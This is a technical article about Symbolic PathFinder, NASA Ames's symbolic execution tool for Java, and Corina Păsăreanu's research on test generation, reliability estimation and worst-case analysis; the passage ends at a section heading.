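# Symbolic PathFinder and Corina Păsăreanu's research on symbolic execution at NASA Ames

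## Symbolic execution, Java PathFinder and Corina Păsăreanu

Symbolic PathFinder (SPF) is an open-source tool for testing Java programs and finding errors in them. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California built it and first described it in 2008. SPF runs a program on symbols that stand for many possible inputs, whereas an ordinary test uses particular values, such as 2 and 1. It works out which inputs would make the program follow each path through the code. Corina Păsăreanu, a computer scientist at Ames and Carnegie Mellon University, has led much of the research behind the tool. She has also long worked on compositional verification, which checks a large system one component at a time.

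SPF came out of a collaboration between Ames and NASA's Johnson Space Center on flight control software for crewed missions. In *Combining Unit-level Symbolic Execution and System-level Concrete Execution for Testing NASA Software*, Păsăreanu, Mehlitz and colleagues (2008) explained why existing methods fell short. Testing, the most widely used method at NASA and elsewhere, finds real errors but may miss others, because a set of tests covers only some of the ways a program can run. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, covers them all and copes with large programs, but it may raise many false alarms. Model checking explores every state a system can reach to see whether any violates a stated property, but the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. A program that reads two 32-bit integers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible starting states, or about 18 billion billion. Ames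 planned to keep testing, but to choose the tests by an exhaustive method.

### How symbolic execution works

That method is symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for many possible inputs and follows each branch those inputs could take. Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate it with a five-line program that computes the absolute difference between two integers, x and y. The program sets a variable called "result" to x − y if x is greater than y, and to y − x otherwise. The last line is an assertion that the result is greater than 0, which means the programmer expects this to be true whenever execution reaches that line.

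A single test with x = 2 and y = 1 shows only that, for those inputs, the program takes the first branch, computes 1 and passes the assertion.

Symbolic execution instead starts with the unknowns X and Y as the values of x and y. As it runs, it builds a path condition, the formula the inputs must satisfy for the program to follow a particular path. The path condition starts as "true" because nothing constrains the inputs yet. At the comparison, X may or may not be greater than Y, so execution splits in two. One branch adds X > Y to its path condition and stores the expression X − Y as the result. The other adds X ≤ Y and stores Y − X. The assertion then splits each branch into a case where it holds and a case where it fails, which makes four paths.

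| Branch | Assertion | Path condition | Example input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x greater than y | holds | X > Y and X − Y > 0 | x = 2, y = 1 |
| x greater than y | fails | X > Y and X − Y ≤ 0 | none (infeasible) |
| x not greater than y | holds | X ≤ Y and Y − X > 0 | x = 1, y = 2 |
| x not greater than y | fails | X ≤ Y and Y − X ≤ 0 | x = 1, y = 1 |

The examples in the last column come from a constraint solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a formula and, if so, supplies them. No values satisfy the second path's conditions, because X − Y cannot be zero or less when X is greater than Y. The path is therefore infeasible, and symbolic execution stops exploring it. The fourth path requires X ≤ Y and Y − X ≤ 0, which are both true only when X equals Y. The result is then 0, and the assertion fails.

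So the tool reports a violation, but it cannot determine which line is wrong. Here the subtraction is correct, since equal numbers differ by 0, and the assertion is too strict. Random testing would probably have missed this case, because two random 32-bit integers are equal only about once in 4.3 billion tries. The values the solver finds for the three feasible paths also serve as test inputs, which together cover every path the program can take.

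The solver finds the second path impossible only if it treats integers as unbounded. Java's 32-bit integers wrap around when they grow too large, so in a real Java program x = 2,147,483,647 and y = −1 give a negative result, and the assertion fails on this path.

The more general difficulty is program size. Each additional branch can double the number of paths, a problem called path explosion. Ten independent branches in a row can produce 1,024 paths, and thirty can produce more than a billion. Path conditions also get longer as programs grow, and a solver can handle only a limited number of constraints, which is one reason Păsăreanu and colleagues considered SPF most effective on single methods or subsystems.

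### From 1976 to Symbolic PathFinder

Symbolic execution is much older than Java: James King and Lori Clarke each published a paper on it in 1976. But it depends on good solvers, which were only maturing in the early 2000s, as Khurshid, Păsăreanu and Visser recall in *Test Input Generation with Java PathFinder* (2018).

Ames had by then begun work on Java PathFinder (JPF), its model checker for Java. The Java Pathfinder Team (2011) dates the start of the project to 1999 and its open-source release to April 2005, when few NASA projects still in development were open source. Like any Java virtual machine, JPF's executes bytecode, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from Java source code. It can also store the state of a running program and backtrack to it later to try a different order of events. This helps it find timing errors between threads, the parts of a program that run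 at the same time, such as deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever.

The first software model checkers, in the 1990s, concentrated on the order of events and were weak at handling data. They either abstracted the data away or needed concrete values for it, according to Sarfraz Khurshid, Păsăreanu and Willem Visser. In 2003 the three published generalized symbolic execution, which used symbols for the data and left the ordering of threads to JPF. The method handles numbers as well as the objects that a program creates and links together in memory. It handles objects by lazy initialization, leaving an input object undefined until the program first reads it and then trying each possibility. The three describe the method as the first of its kind that could "in principle" systematically test properties of both data and ordering.

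Before that, applying a model checker to real software usually meant creating a simplified version of the software first. The award committee of ETAPS (2021), a group of European conferences on software, honoured the 2003 paper for showing that symbolic execution made this step unnecessary. A second paper, published in 2004, described how to generate tests for code that manipulates complex data structures. Its techniques could use a precondition (a constraint that the code's inputs are assumed to satisfy) written in ordinary Java.

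These early versions, up to and including a tool called JPF-SE in 2007, used instrumentation, which meant rewriting the program before running it. They replaced concrete types with symbolic ones, and operations such as addition with calls to special methods. This could be slow because JPF had to execute a whole set of bytecodes for each one replaced. Keeping the rewriting to a minimum also required a preliminary analysis to estimate which parts of the program depended on symbolic inputs. SPF, which the 2008 paper calls Symbolic JPF, needs neither the rewriting nor the analysis. It changes how JPF interprets the bytecodes and tracks what is symbolic while the program runs.

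SPF was a team effort from the start. The 2008 paper had seven authors, five of them at Ames: Păsăreanu, Peter Mehlitz, David Bushnell, Karen Gundy-Burlet and Michael Lowry. Suzette Person was at the University of Nebraska and Mark Pape at Johnson Space Center. The team thanked Visser for early guidance. They tried SPF on the Onboard Abort Executive, prototype software for deciding whether and how a crewed spacecraft should abort its ascent. By 2011 SPF had users at NASA, in universities and in industry, according to *Corina Pasareanu*, a biography for that year's International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). Păsăreanu, Visser, Bushnell, Jaco Geldenhuys, Mehlitz and Neha Rungta published a journal article on SPF in 2013. *RECON* (2026), a paper on constraint analysis with the help of language models, cites the article.

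### Păsăreanu's career and awards

Păsăreanu studied computer science at the Politehnica University of Bucharest, earning a bachelor's degree in 1994 and a master's in 1995. She received her doctorate from Kansas State University in 2001 under Matthew Dwyer. Dwyer's *Curriculum Vitae* lists his own adviser as Lori Clarke, one of the two pioneers of symbolic execution in 1976.

The work on modular reasoning in her dissertation, *Abstraction and Modular Reasoning for the Verification of Software*, led to her work on compositional verification. That interest goes back at least as far as her interest in symbolic execution. In NASA's *Selected Presentations*, a list of her talks, the earliest entry is a 1999 talk on checking software component by component, and the combination of symbolic execution with model checking first appears in 2002. By 2004 she was speaking at Ames about verifying control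 software for K9, one of the centre's rovers.

Păsăreanu has done her research in the Robust Software Engineering group at Ames, but her employer for much of that time was Carnegie Mellon. A copy of her NASA home page from about 2009 names the university as her employer. A later page from VeriS, her research group there, lists her as an associate research professor with CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security institute. In a 2025 paper she also lists KBR, a NASA contractor, as an affiliation. Her profile for the 2026 International Symposium on Software Testing and Analysis (ISSTA) lists Carnegie Mellon and NASA Ames.

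Four of her papers have won awards for their influence ten or more years after they appeared:

- In 2010 ICSE gave its Most Influential Paper award to *Bandera*, which Păsăreanu, Dwyer and five others had presented there in 2000. Bandera extracts finite-state models from Java source code. These are simplified versions of a program, small enough for a model checker to explore. The paper also won that year's Impact Paper Award from ACM SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).
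- In 2018 ISSTA gave its Retrospective Impact Paper Award to the 2004 paper on test generation with JPF, by Visser, Păsăreanu and Khurshid.
- Also in 2018, *Differential Symbolic Execution* (2008), by Person, Dwyer, Sebastian Elbaum and Păsăreanu, won the Test of Time Award of ESEC/FSE, another software engineering conference. Differential symbolic execution computes precisely how a change to a program alters its behaviour, and saves effort by exploiting the similarity between the old version and the new one, as Elbaum explains in *FSE Test of Time Award*.
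- In 2021 ETAPS gave its Test of Time Award to the 2003 paper on generalized symbolic execution.

The ACM made Păsăreanu a Fellow in its 2023 class "for contributions to the development and application of symbolic execution and compositional verification". Her collaborators Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser won ISSTA's 2022 Test of Time Award, which she did not share, for *Probabilistic Symbolic Execution*, a 2012 paper on calculating how likely a program is to follow each of its paths.

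The online bibliography *Corina Pasareanu* lists at least 226 of her papers from 1998 to 2026, and many of the latest concern code that language models write. One of them is *Agentic AI Software Engineers*, an opinion piece that first circulated in 2025 and came out in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026. In it, Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) argue that the main obstacle to AI software engineers is that developers do not trust them, and that programming will have to address trust as well as scale. They think AI agents could earn that trust by running tests and analysis tools on the code they produce, or by writing a formal specification along with the code so that a program can verify one against the other. They expect people to delegate work to such agents and continue to oversee it. The article includes anecdotes from clients of AutoCodeRover, an agent that fixes bugs,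 which suggest that developers hesitate over AI-generated code partly because there is so much of it, but it reports no experiment of its own.

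## How Symbolic PathFinder runs Java programs on symbolic inputs

Symbolic PathFinder (SPF) extends Java PathFinder (JPF), which interprets a program's bytecode one instruction at a time. JPF's designers made several parts of the interpreter replaceable. SPF changes what the instructions do with data and relies on JPF for searching and backtracking.

### Symbolic instructions

When JPF loads a method, a component called an instruction factory turns each bytecode instruction into an object that JPF can execute. SPF supplies its own factory, whose instructions extend JPF's originals. They run new code when their data is symbolic and the original code otherwise.

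SPF stores symbols and expressions in attributes, which are extra pieces of information that JPF can attach to a program's ordinary values. JPF can do this for values in the fields of objects, in the local variables of each method, and on the operand stack, a scratch area for the inputs and results of instructions. JPF copies the attribute whenever it copies the value, so Păsăreanu and colleagues had to replace only the instructions that compute, compare or convert numbers, not those that merely move data.

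For example, a program might contain the test "if x + 5 is less than 0", where x is a symbolic input X. The compiler turns this test into an addition, IADD, and a conditional jump, IFGE, which skips the body of the "if" when the number on top of the stack is 0 or more.

JPF's original IADD takes two numbers off the stack and puts back their sum. SPF's version first checks whether either number has an attribute. If neither does, both are concrete and the original code runs. Here x has the attribute X, so SPF builds the expression X + 5, puts a 0 on the stack as a placeholder and attaches the expression to it. Later symbolic instructions use the expression instead of the 0.

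The original IFGE would compare the number with 0 and take one branch. SPF's version creates a choice generator, JPF's mechanism for branching execution, with two options. One adds X + 5 ≥ 0 to the path condition and jumps, and the other adds X + 5 < 0 and continues into the body of the "if". SPF passes each extended path condition to a constraint solver. If the solver finds it unsatisfiable, JPF backtracks to the choice and tries the next option.

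Because SPF checks the operands each time an instruction runs, it does not need the preliminary analysis that earlier tools used. That analysis had to be conservative, so those tools could rewrite code that only ever handled concrete data. Checking during the run also lets SPF mix concrete and symbolic data freely.

Because SPF works on bytecode, it can also analyse anything that can be translated into Java. In 2021, for example, Păsăreanu and others presented NeuroSPF, which translated neural networks into Java so that SPF could analyse them.

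### Lazy initialization

An input may also be an object that refers to other objects. In a linked list, each node holds a value and a "next" reference to the following node, and the list can have any length. *Symbolic PathFinder* (Păsăreanu and Rungta, 2010) describes three options that SPF tries when the program first reads an undefined "next": null, which ends the list; a new node whose own fields are still undefined; or a node that already exists. If the reference could lead to objects of several related classes, SPF tries each class. SPF gives a numeric field a new symbol.

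Including existing nodes handles aliasing, where two references lead to the same object. The lecture slides *Symbolic Execution and Software Testing Part 1* (Păsăreanu, 2012) give the example of a method that swaps the first two nodes of a list if their values are in the wrong order. The first node is A, with value a. Reading A's "next" gives three options: null, a new node B with value b, or A itself. If it is B, the method compares a with b, and reads B's "next" only if a is greater. That read has four options, because there are now two existing nodes, A and B.

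| A's "next" | Values | B's "next" | List after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| null | any | no B | unchanged |
| A | any | no B | unchanged |
| B | a ≤ b | not read | unchanged |
| B | a > b | null | B, A |
| B | a > b | a new node C | B, A, C and whatever follows |
| B | a > b | A | B, then A repeated forever |
| B | a > b | B | B and A alternating forever |

These seven cases cover every list the method could receive, because the method never reads past B's "next". A human tester might easily forget the case where B points back to A. The list is then a ring of two nodes, and the swap breaks it by making A point to itself. This is an error only if the method is supposed to work on rings. If not, a precondition can exclude them.

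However, the number of cases grows quickly. Once a program has reached n nodes, the next undefined reference has n + 2 options, so a program that follows many references soon produces more shapes than SPF can explore.

### Threads and loops

JPF treats the order in which threads run as another choice. When several threads could run next, it tries each one, skipping orders that cannot affect the result. The same search therefore covers branches, aliasing and threads. Păsăreanu, Visser, Bushnell and colleagues (2013) describe this combination in their journal article *Symbolic PathFinder*. In one application, SPF found two deadlocks and a race condition (an error that depends on which thread acts first) in programs using Vector, a class in the Java 1.4 standard library. According to Păsăreanu and Rungta, each program had about 7,200 lines, and each search took between 4 and 8 seconds and used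 less than 70 megabytes of memory.

Loops are harder because execution splits at every test of the loop condition. Suppose x starts at 0 and a program adds 1 to it while x is less than n, where the input n has the symbolic value N. The loop ends at once if N ≤ 0, after one pass if N = 1, after two if N = 2, and so on. This short loop has 2,147,483,648 paths with 32-bit integers and infinitely many with unbounded integers.

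On concrete data, JPF skips states it has already visited. SPF does not do this by default, because no algorithm can always decide whether two symbolic states match when the data is unbounded. Instead, it limits either the depth of the search or the number of constraints in a path condition.

Because of the limit, SPF can miss errors. If it allows ten passes through the loop, SPF covers every n up to 10 but misses an error that occurs only when n is 11. A search that finds no errors then shows only that there are none within the limit. The search is exhaustive only if every path ends before reaching the limit and the solver handles every path condition correctly.

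*JPF–SE*, by Anand, Păsăreanu and Visser, describes two ways that SPF's 2007 predecessor could do better on some programs. It could compare simplified versions of symbolic states and backtrack when it reached one that matched an earlier one. It could also prove simple properties without running every pass through a loop, but the user had to supply loop invariants, which are statements that remain true on each pass.

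### Switching from concrete to symbolic execution

Because instructions without symbolic operands run as usual, SPF can start by running a program concretely. The user names a method and chooses which of its inputs to make symbolic. When the method is first called, a listener, a component that monitors the run, attaches symbols to those inputs. Execution is symbolic from then on, and SPF prints the test cases when the method returns. The user doesn't have to write a special program to call the method, since the existing one has already set everything up.

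The trigger can also be a condition on the program's data. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the example of a server that runs for a long time. Exploring all its states symbolically might be impossible, but SPF could run it concretely until it reached a suspicious state and then explore symbolically from there. They also suggest extending existing tests. An old test fills a data structure with concrete elements, and SPF then executes only the next insertion or removal symbolically. The concrete values make path conditions simpler and easier to solve. But the results hold only for the situation the concrete run set up, and the same method might fail in another.

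Concolic testing, whose name blends "concrete" and "symbolic", performs both kinds of execution at once, whereas SPF uses a concrete run to prepare for a symbolic one. DART, published in 2005, runs a program on random inputs and records the constraints along the path the program takes. It then reverses one constraint, solves for inputs that would take the other branch, and runs the program again. CUTE, from the same year, extends the method to data structures.

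Concrete values help when the solver cannot handle a constraint. In an example from Păsăreanu, a program fails if y equals x cubed. The solver cannot handle cubes, so symbolic execution without concrete values could not get past this condition. DART happens to start with x = 3 and y = 7. It has already computed the cube as 27, so it solves y = 27 instead, and the next run, with x = 3 and y = 27, exposes the failure.

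SPF handles threads better than concolic tools do. Păsăreanu and Rungta wrote in 2010 that concolic tools did not handle threads systematically. The difference was one of degree, since jCUTE, the Java version of CUTE, did test programs with several threads.

### What constraint solvers cannot handle

SPF has the same problem with cubes and with library code that JPF cannot interpret. It has a partial solution for mathematical functions. When a program computes the sine of x + 1, SPF intercepts the call, stores the expression sin(X + 1) and sends it to one of the few solvers that accept such functions.

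In 2011, Păsăreanu, Rungta and Visser presented a more general remedy at ISSTA, called mixed concrete-symbolic solving, which borrows from DART. It splits a path condition into a part the solver can handle and a part it can't, solves the first part, and uses the solution to compute the operations in the second part concretely. Suppose a path requires x > 2 and y = x³. The solver might choose x = 3, the program would compute 27, and y = 27 would complete the solution. But the method can miss solutions. If the path also required y = 64, x = 3 would fail, even though x = 4 works.

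*Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (Bouras and Mechtaev, 2026) presents Gordian, which works with KLEE, a symbolic execution engine used mainly for C programs. Gordian uses a language model to write small helper programs for code that the solver can't handle. One kind of helper runs a calculation backwards.

They demonstrate it on a mathematical function with a branch that requires the sine and cosine of x to have opposite signs, while an earlier test requires x to be at least 2 or at most −2:

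1. Gordian replaces the sine and cosine with new symbols, and the solver proposes 10 and −1. No angle has such a sine.
2. The helper program finds the angle that comes closest, about 1.67.
3. This is too small for the earlier test, so Gordian moves to the nearest value that passes, 2.0.
4. The sine of 2.0 is about 0.909 and the cosine about −0.416, so the signs differ. Gordian runs the original program on 2.0 to confirm that it reaches the branch.

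Gordian covered 28.5 to 115.2% more code than the strongest conventional tool across three sets of test programs, and 74.1 to 189.8% more than the strongest tool built around a language model. Another kind of helper addresses the problem that lazy initialization runs into by limiting the shapes of data structures. In a demonstration with ten references, KLEE alone failed to reach the target code in 10 minutes, while Gordian covered it in 2 seconds by trying five shapes that the language model had proposed. The final check on the original program keeps a bad helper from producing a false result, but it cannot recover a path that the helper caused Gordian to miss, such as one that needs a sixth shape.

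*NEUROTESTGEN* (Zhang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests Java and divides the work differently. It sends paths that involve only numbers to a solver, and paths that involve objects, strings or library calls to a language model. In the 14 open-source projects it was tested on, 81% of paths were of the second kind, which suggests that a numerical solver cannot handle much of ordinary Java. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, its tests covered 75.9% of lines on average, compared with 70.9% for Panta, an earlier tool that relies more heavily on the model. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 92.9% and 91.7%, so the better model closed most of the gap by itself. NeuroTestGen also skips loop bodies during its symbolic analysis, so it does not solve the problem of loop bounds.

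A solver's answer depends on the kind of arithmetic it uses. In the earlier example with x and y, one path was infeasible with unbounded integers but reachable with Java's 32-bit ones. SPF's predecessor could use either kind of solver. Anand and colleagues compared several of them on two programs, using the fastest type of connection for each. On TreeMap, a data structure from the Java library, Omega, which uses unbounded integers, took 1 minute 39 seconds. STP, which models integers as strings of 32 bits, had not finished after an hour. On a small program for aircraft collision avoidance, Omega took 3 seconds and STP took 31. The two solvers differ in more than their arithmetic, but exact solving was clearly slow in 2007. Three years later, SPF still had only preliminary support for bit-level arithmetic.

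### Path explosion and path merging

Faster solvers do not help much when a program has too many paths. Păsăreanu and Rungta acknowledged that SPF scaled poorly because its search was exhaustive. They said they were working on running it in parallel, which divides the paths among several machines but does not reduce their number.

Java Ranger, a tool that builds on SPF, reduces the number of paths by merging them. Suppose a program sets z to 1 if x is positive and to 2 otherwise, then continues for another thousand lines. SPF would execute those lines twice, but Java Ranger executes them once, with z equal to the expression "1 if X > 0, otherwise 2", and the solver handles both cases.

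To do this, Java Ranger first searches the bytecode for branches and the points where their two sides rejoin. During the run, it fills in the current values, inserts the bodies of any methods called between those points, and replaces the fields of objects with temporary variables. It then adds the resulting single formula to the path condition. In *A Formal Semantics for Java Symbolic Evaluation using Large-Block Encoding*, Hussein, McCamant and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that examines a 32-bit number bit by bit. By their count, ordinary symbolic execution would have to explore 2<sup>32</sup> paths, about 4.3 billion, and Java Ranger at most 16.

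Java Ranger can merge branches inside a loop but cannot summarise the whole loop. It also cannot summarise code that creates objects or throws exceptions, so it explores those cases separately. When merging fails altogether, it falls back on ordinary symbolic execution. Merged formulas are also larger, which shifts some of the work to the solver.

They are also easy to get wrong. While trying to prove that the merging steps preserve a program's behaviour, Hussein and colleagues found an error that had been in Java Ranger since 2020. In rare cases, when several references led to the same object, the tool could process changes to the object's fields in the wrong order. Neither the tool's tests nor the annual software verification competition, SV-COMP, had exposed the error, and Java Ranger had won gold medals there in 2020, 2021 and 2025. The researchers' handwritten proof covers a simplified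 version of Java and assumes that the underlying symbolic execution engine is correct.

### SPF in the 2026 verification competition

SV-COMP tests that assumption, at least indirectly, by running tools on programs whose right answers the organisers have recorded. A tool earns 2 points for correctly reporting that a program satisfies a property and 1 for correctly reporting a violation. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for declaring a faulty program correct. The 2026 competition had 1,731 Java tasks. In some, tools had to determine whether an assertion could fail, as in the x and y example, and in the others, whether the program could stop with a runtime exception.

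SPF and Java Ranger took part as inactive entries, meaning that the organisers ran them without the support of a development team and left them out of the ranking. The table compares their scores with those of SWAT, from the University of Lübeck, and the winner, JBMC, from the company Diffblue. The overall scores come from *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026), and the others come from the results page of SV-COMP (2026).

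| Tool | Status | Overall | Assertions | Runtime exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBMC | active | 1,561 | 283 | 1,130 |
| SWAT | active | 1,291 | 753 | 542 |
| Java Ranger | inactive | 1,059 | 753 | 343 |
| SPF | inactive | −4,741 | −748 | none listed |
| Maximum | | 2,821 | 1,286 | 1,457 |

SPF's overall score of −4,741 is hard to interpret. The results page has a dash under runtime exceptions, which means SPF did not run on those tasks. But under the competition's formula, its score of −748 on assertions alone would give only about −657 overall. The assertion score is safer to compare, but it is also poor. A wrong answer loses at most 32 points, so SPF must have given at least 24 wrong answers.

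The result is weaker evidence about symbolic execution in general, because Java Ranger, which is built on SPF, tied with SWAT for the highest assertion score of all 11 Java tools. Readers also cannot tell from the score what went wrong in SPF. Hussein and colleagues point out that a tool may wrongly report that a program is safe because its search stopped before reaching the error or because it incorrectly analyzed code it did reach, and that users often cannot tell which. Even JBMC, the winner, reported that 13 faulty programs were correct.

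## Computing tests, failure probabilities and worst-case inputs from path conditions

Solving a path condition gives a test for one path. Counting the inputs that satisfy it shows how likely the program is to take that path. If SPF also measures how much time or memory each path uses, the condition of the path that uses the most describes the worst-case inputs.

### Tests for the Onboard Abort Executive

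The Onboard Abort Executive (OAE) was prototype software for NASA's planned Crew Exploration Vehicle. During ascent, it reads data such as the altitude and the launch vehicle's internal pressures and compares them with flight rules. If the vehicle breaks a rule, the OAE works out which aborts are possible and picks the safest for the crew. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a Java model of it that had about 600 lines of code and 65 input variables. Until then, engineers at Johnson Space Center had written the tests by hand.

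The team first added safety requirements to the code as assertions. One required the program to choose an abort mode whenever the vehicle broke a flight rule, and another forbade it to choose one otherwise. SPF then generated tests to cover the rules and abort modes. The first tests included cases that broke several rules at once, which the early prototype could not handle, so the team made JPF backtrack whenever a path broke a second rule.

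This produced about 200 tests in less than a minute. They covered all 27 flight rules and all 7 abort modes, according to Păsăreanu's slides from 2024. Writing tests by hand had taken more than 20 hours and still missed some combinations of rule and abort mode. Random testing covered only a few rules and never reached an abort. A typical path condition had 70 to 85 constraints, and random values seldom satisfy so many at once.

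While generating the tests, SPF found a case in which the vehicle broke a flight rule but the program chose no abort. The developers corrected this error. The engineers at Johnson reran the tests on the next version of the OAE, and one test exposed a significant design error. Fixing it meant changing several other modules as well as the code for flight rules and aborts.

Each test recorded the abort mode that the program should choose. SPF derives its tests from the code, so this was presumably the mode that the first version chose. Such a test can show that a later version behaves differently, but an engineer has to decide which version is right.

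SPF's own developers carried out the study, which covered one prototype. The comparison of one minute with 20 hours also leaves out the manual work SPF needed, which was to translate the OAE into Java, write a program to call it and describe which inputs were realistic.

### Excluding impossible inputs

That last task arose because the team analysed the OAE separately from the rest of the vehicle. SPF had no information about physics, and one of its early tests had the vehicle travelling at 24,000 feet per second at an altitude of zero. The program could process these values, even though they could not occur in a real launch.

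The team excluded such cases with preconditions, which SPF added to the path condition before it began symbolic execution. Experts supplied some of these preconditions, and the team derived others from ANTARES, a simulator that NASA engineers used to study spacecraft trajectories. ANTARES can run many simulated flights with randomly varied starting data and log the values that reach the OAE. For each relevant input, the team allowed values from min − δ to max + δ, where min and max are the smallest and largest logged values and δ is an extra margin.

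Setting a separate range for each input cannot exclude every impossible combination. A vehicle on its way to orbit can have an altitude of zero or a speed near 24,000 feet per second, but not both at once. Excluding that pair requires a constraint that relates speed to altitude, and the team wrote some preconditions as simple functions of the inputs. With the preconditions in place, SPF generated no physically impossible tests and still achieved the coverage the team wanted.

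A precondition learned from simulations may also exclude inputs that can really occur. For example, a faulty sensor could report values that appeared in none of the runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues warned that such preconditions might hide some of the program's behaviour, so they added δ to widen the ranges. This does not correct a wrong assumption about how two inputs are related, and they left open how to loosen constraints of that kind.

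### Counting inputs to estimate reliability

A test can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. *Reliability Analysis in Symbolic Pathfinder* (Filieri, Păsăreanu and Visser, 2013) estimates this frequency using model counting, which counts the inputs that satisfy a formula.

In an example from Păsăreanu's slides, a program takes two inputs, a spin speed and a pressure, each with 100 possible values. The program fails if the speed is above 70 and the pressure is above 80. There are 30 such speeds and 20 such pressures, so 30 × 20 = 600 of the 10,000 possible pairs cause a failure. If all pairs are equally likely, the probability of failure is 6%.

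In practice some inputs are more common than others. The user can describe this with a usage profile, which divides the possible inputs into scenarios that do not overlap and gives each a probability. If c<sub>i</sub> is the constraint that defines scenario i, p<sub>i</sub> is its probability, PC is a path condition and # means "the number of inputs that satisfy", then

probability of the path = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> × #(PC and c<sub>i</sub>) / #(c<sub>i</sub>).

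Suppose the speed in the example is above 70 only 10% of the time. That scenario contains 3,000 inputs, and 600 of them (20%) lead to failure. The other scenario contains no failures, so the probability of failure is 0.1 × 20%, or 2%.

The tool avoids counting inputs one by one where it can. It splits a path condition into parts that share no variables, counts the solutions to each part and multiplies the resulting probabilities. It also saves the results for reuse, because many path conditions share their first constraints. A program called LattE counts the solutions to linear constraints on integers. For lists and trees, the researchers proposed using Korat, which generates all the structures up to a chosen size that meet a condition.

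How often a bug causes failures depends on the usage profile. Filieri and colleagues analysed a binary tree, a data structure in which each item can have up to two others below it. The tree had a bug that appeared only when a program deleted an item with others below it. They considered sequences of five operations, each adding or deleting a number from 0 to 9. The tree worked correctly 99.46% of the time when additions and deletions were equally likely, and 99.89% of the time when 75% of the operations were deletions, probably because a program that mostly deletes seldom builds a tree with more than one level. The bug never appeared when the numbers always arrived in ascending order.

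### Paths that SPF did not finish

The limit on search depth leaves some paths unfinished, so SPF cannot determine whether they would succeed or fail. Filieri and colleagues call these paths "grey" and calculate their probability in the same way. They define the confidence of the analysis as 1 minus that probability.

Their example is a simplified controller for an aircraft's wing flap. The flap has positions from 0 to 15, and a motor moves it 10 units at a time towards a target while the wind pushes it one way or the other. The program fails if the flap goes past either end. The table shows the results for light wind.

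| Depth limit | Success | Failure | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.7% | 27.9% | 12.4% |
| 30 | 65.4% | 32.4% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 65.7% | 32.7% | 1.6% |
| 70 | 65.9% | 33.0% | 1.1% |

At a depth limit of 70, the true reliability is between 65.9% and 67.0%, depending on how many of the grey paths succeed. Raising the limit to 500 did not change these bounds. On the grey paths, the wind keeps the flap from ever settling near its target, so the loop never ends. If the grey share stays the same as the search goes deeper, the program may therefore contain an infinite loop.

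When a program has several threads, the probability of failure also depends on the order in which the threads run. The tool reports the best and worst orders. When Filieri and colleagues added a second, weaker motor in its own thread, the best order was to use the strong motor as much as possible and then the weak one, a method control engineers already use for flaps. But the number of orders grew so quickly that the researchers had to stop at a depth of 20, where the confidence for that best order was only 52%.

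### How likely the OAE was to call an abort

Filieri and colleagues also applied the method to a version of the OAE with about 1,400 lines and 36 inputs. This version had no known errors, so they counted an abort as a "failure" even though the software was working correctly. The reliability they calculated is the probability that the vehicle breaks no flight rule.

SPF found 3,754 paths, of which 432 ended in an abort. In the most detailed usage profile, thrust and tank pressure followed bell-shaped distributions, which the researchers divided into 20 scenarios. The whole analysis took 20.5 seconds and gave a reliability of about 0.99999997, or roughly one abort in 39 million runs. With every input spread evenly over its range, the abort rate was about one in 55 million. Hardly any inputs followed those 432 paths, which would explain why random testing in 2008, though on a different version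 of the code, had reached no aborts.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions about the inputs. The ranges came from experts and simulations, again with a margin δ. The profile treated 34 of the 36 inputs as uniformly distributed and independent within their ranges, but many readings change together in a real ascent. The result also seems to apply to a single set of readings, whereas the OAE checks them throughout the ascent, so it does not estimate how many launches would end in an abort.

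Larger programs can have too many paths to count this way. In *Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling*, Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed analysing a random sample of paths instead.

### Measuring how much a program reveals

Counting can also measure how much of a secret a program leaks. Phan's *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) defines the leak, in bits, as an attacker's uncertainty about the secret before observing the program minus the uncertainty afterwards. Păsăreanu's slides apply this to a program that checks a four-bit password one bit at a time, pauses after each correct bit and stops at the first wrong one. Of the 256 combinations of password and guess, 128 fail at the first bit, 64 at the second, 32 at the third and 16 at the fourth, and 16 succeed. Each outcome takes a different time, so an attacker who times the program learns 1.875 bits on average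 from one guess. An attacker who sees only whether the program accepted the guess learns 0.337 bits on average. The remedy is to check all four bits every time, with the same pause after each.

### Finding the inputs that take longest

Some inputs make a program so slow that an attacker can use them to make a service unavailable. SPF can find them by computing the running time of each path and solving the condition of the slowest one, but only when the input is small enough for SPF to explore every path. Luckow, Kersten and Păsăreanu extended SPF to larger inputs in *Symbolic Complexity Analysis using Context-preserving Histories*, with a method now called SPF-WCA (for worst-case analysis).

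SPF-WCA first explores every path at a small input size and records which branches the worst-case path takes. At larger sizes, it follows only these recorded choices, called a "policy". If the policy determines every choice, SPF has just one path to explore, however large the input.

A policy often has to take earlier choices into account. One example program searches a list of 15-character keys, comparing two keys character by character and stopping at the first difference. The search takes longest when the key it is looking for differs from every key in the list only in the last character. On this slowest path, the answer to "are these characters different?" is "no" 14 times and then "yes" for each pair of keys. If a policy ignores history, it records only that both answers occur, so it rules out neither. SPF-WCA records that "yes" comes after 14 "no"s, and restarts the count each time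 the program compares two keys.

SPF had to explore 11,656 paths for a list of three keys without a policy, but only one path for each length up to 250 with a policy. The longest list still took two hours. SPF-WCA then fits a curve to the costs. Here the cost was 15 times the number of keys, as one would expect from the code.

Luckow and colleagues tested the method on programs from a cybersecurity project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They found 21 weaknesses of this kind, 87.5% of those the programs were meant to contain. One program unpacked ZIP files, including any nested inside them. It limited how many files could wait in the queue but not how many it processed in total. The researchers used the constraints from SPF-WCA to build a 440-byte ZIP file that unpacks into a copy of itself, so the program never finished.

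### When a policy learned on small inputs is reliable

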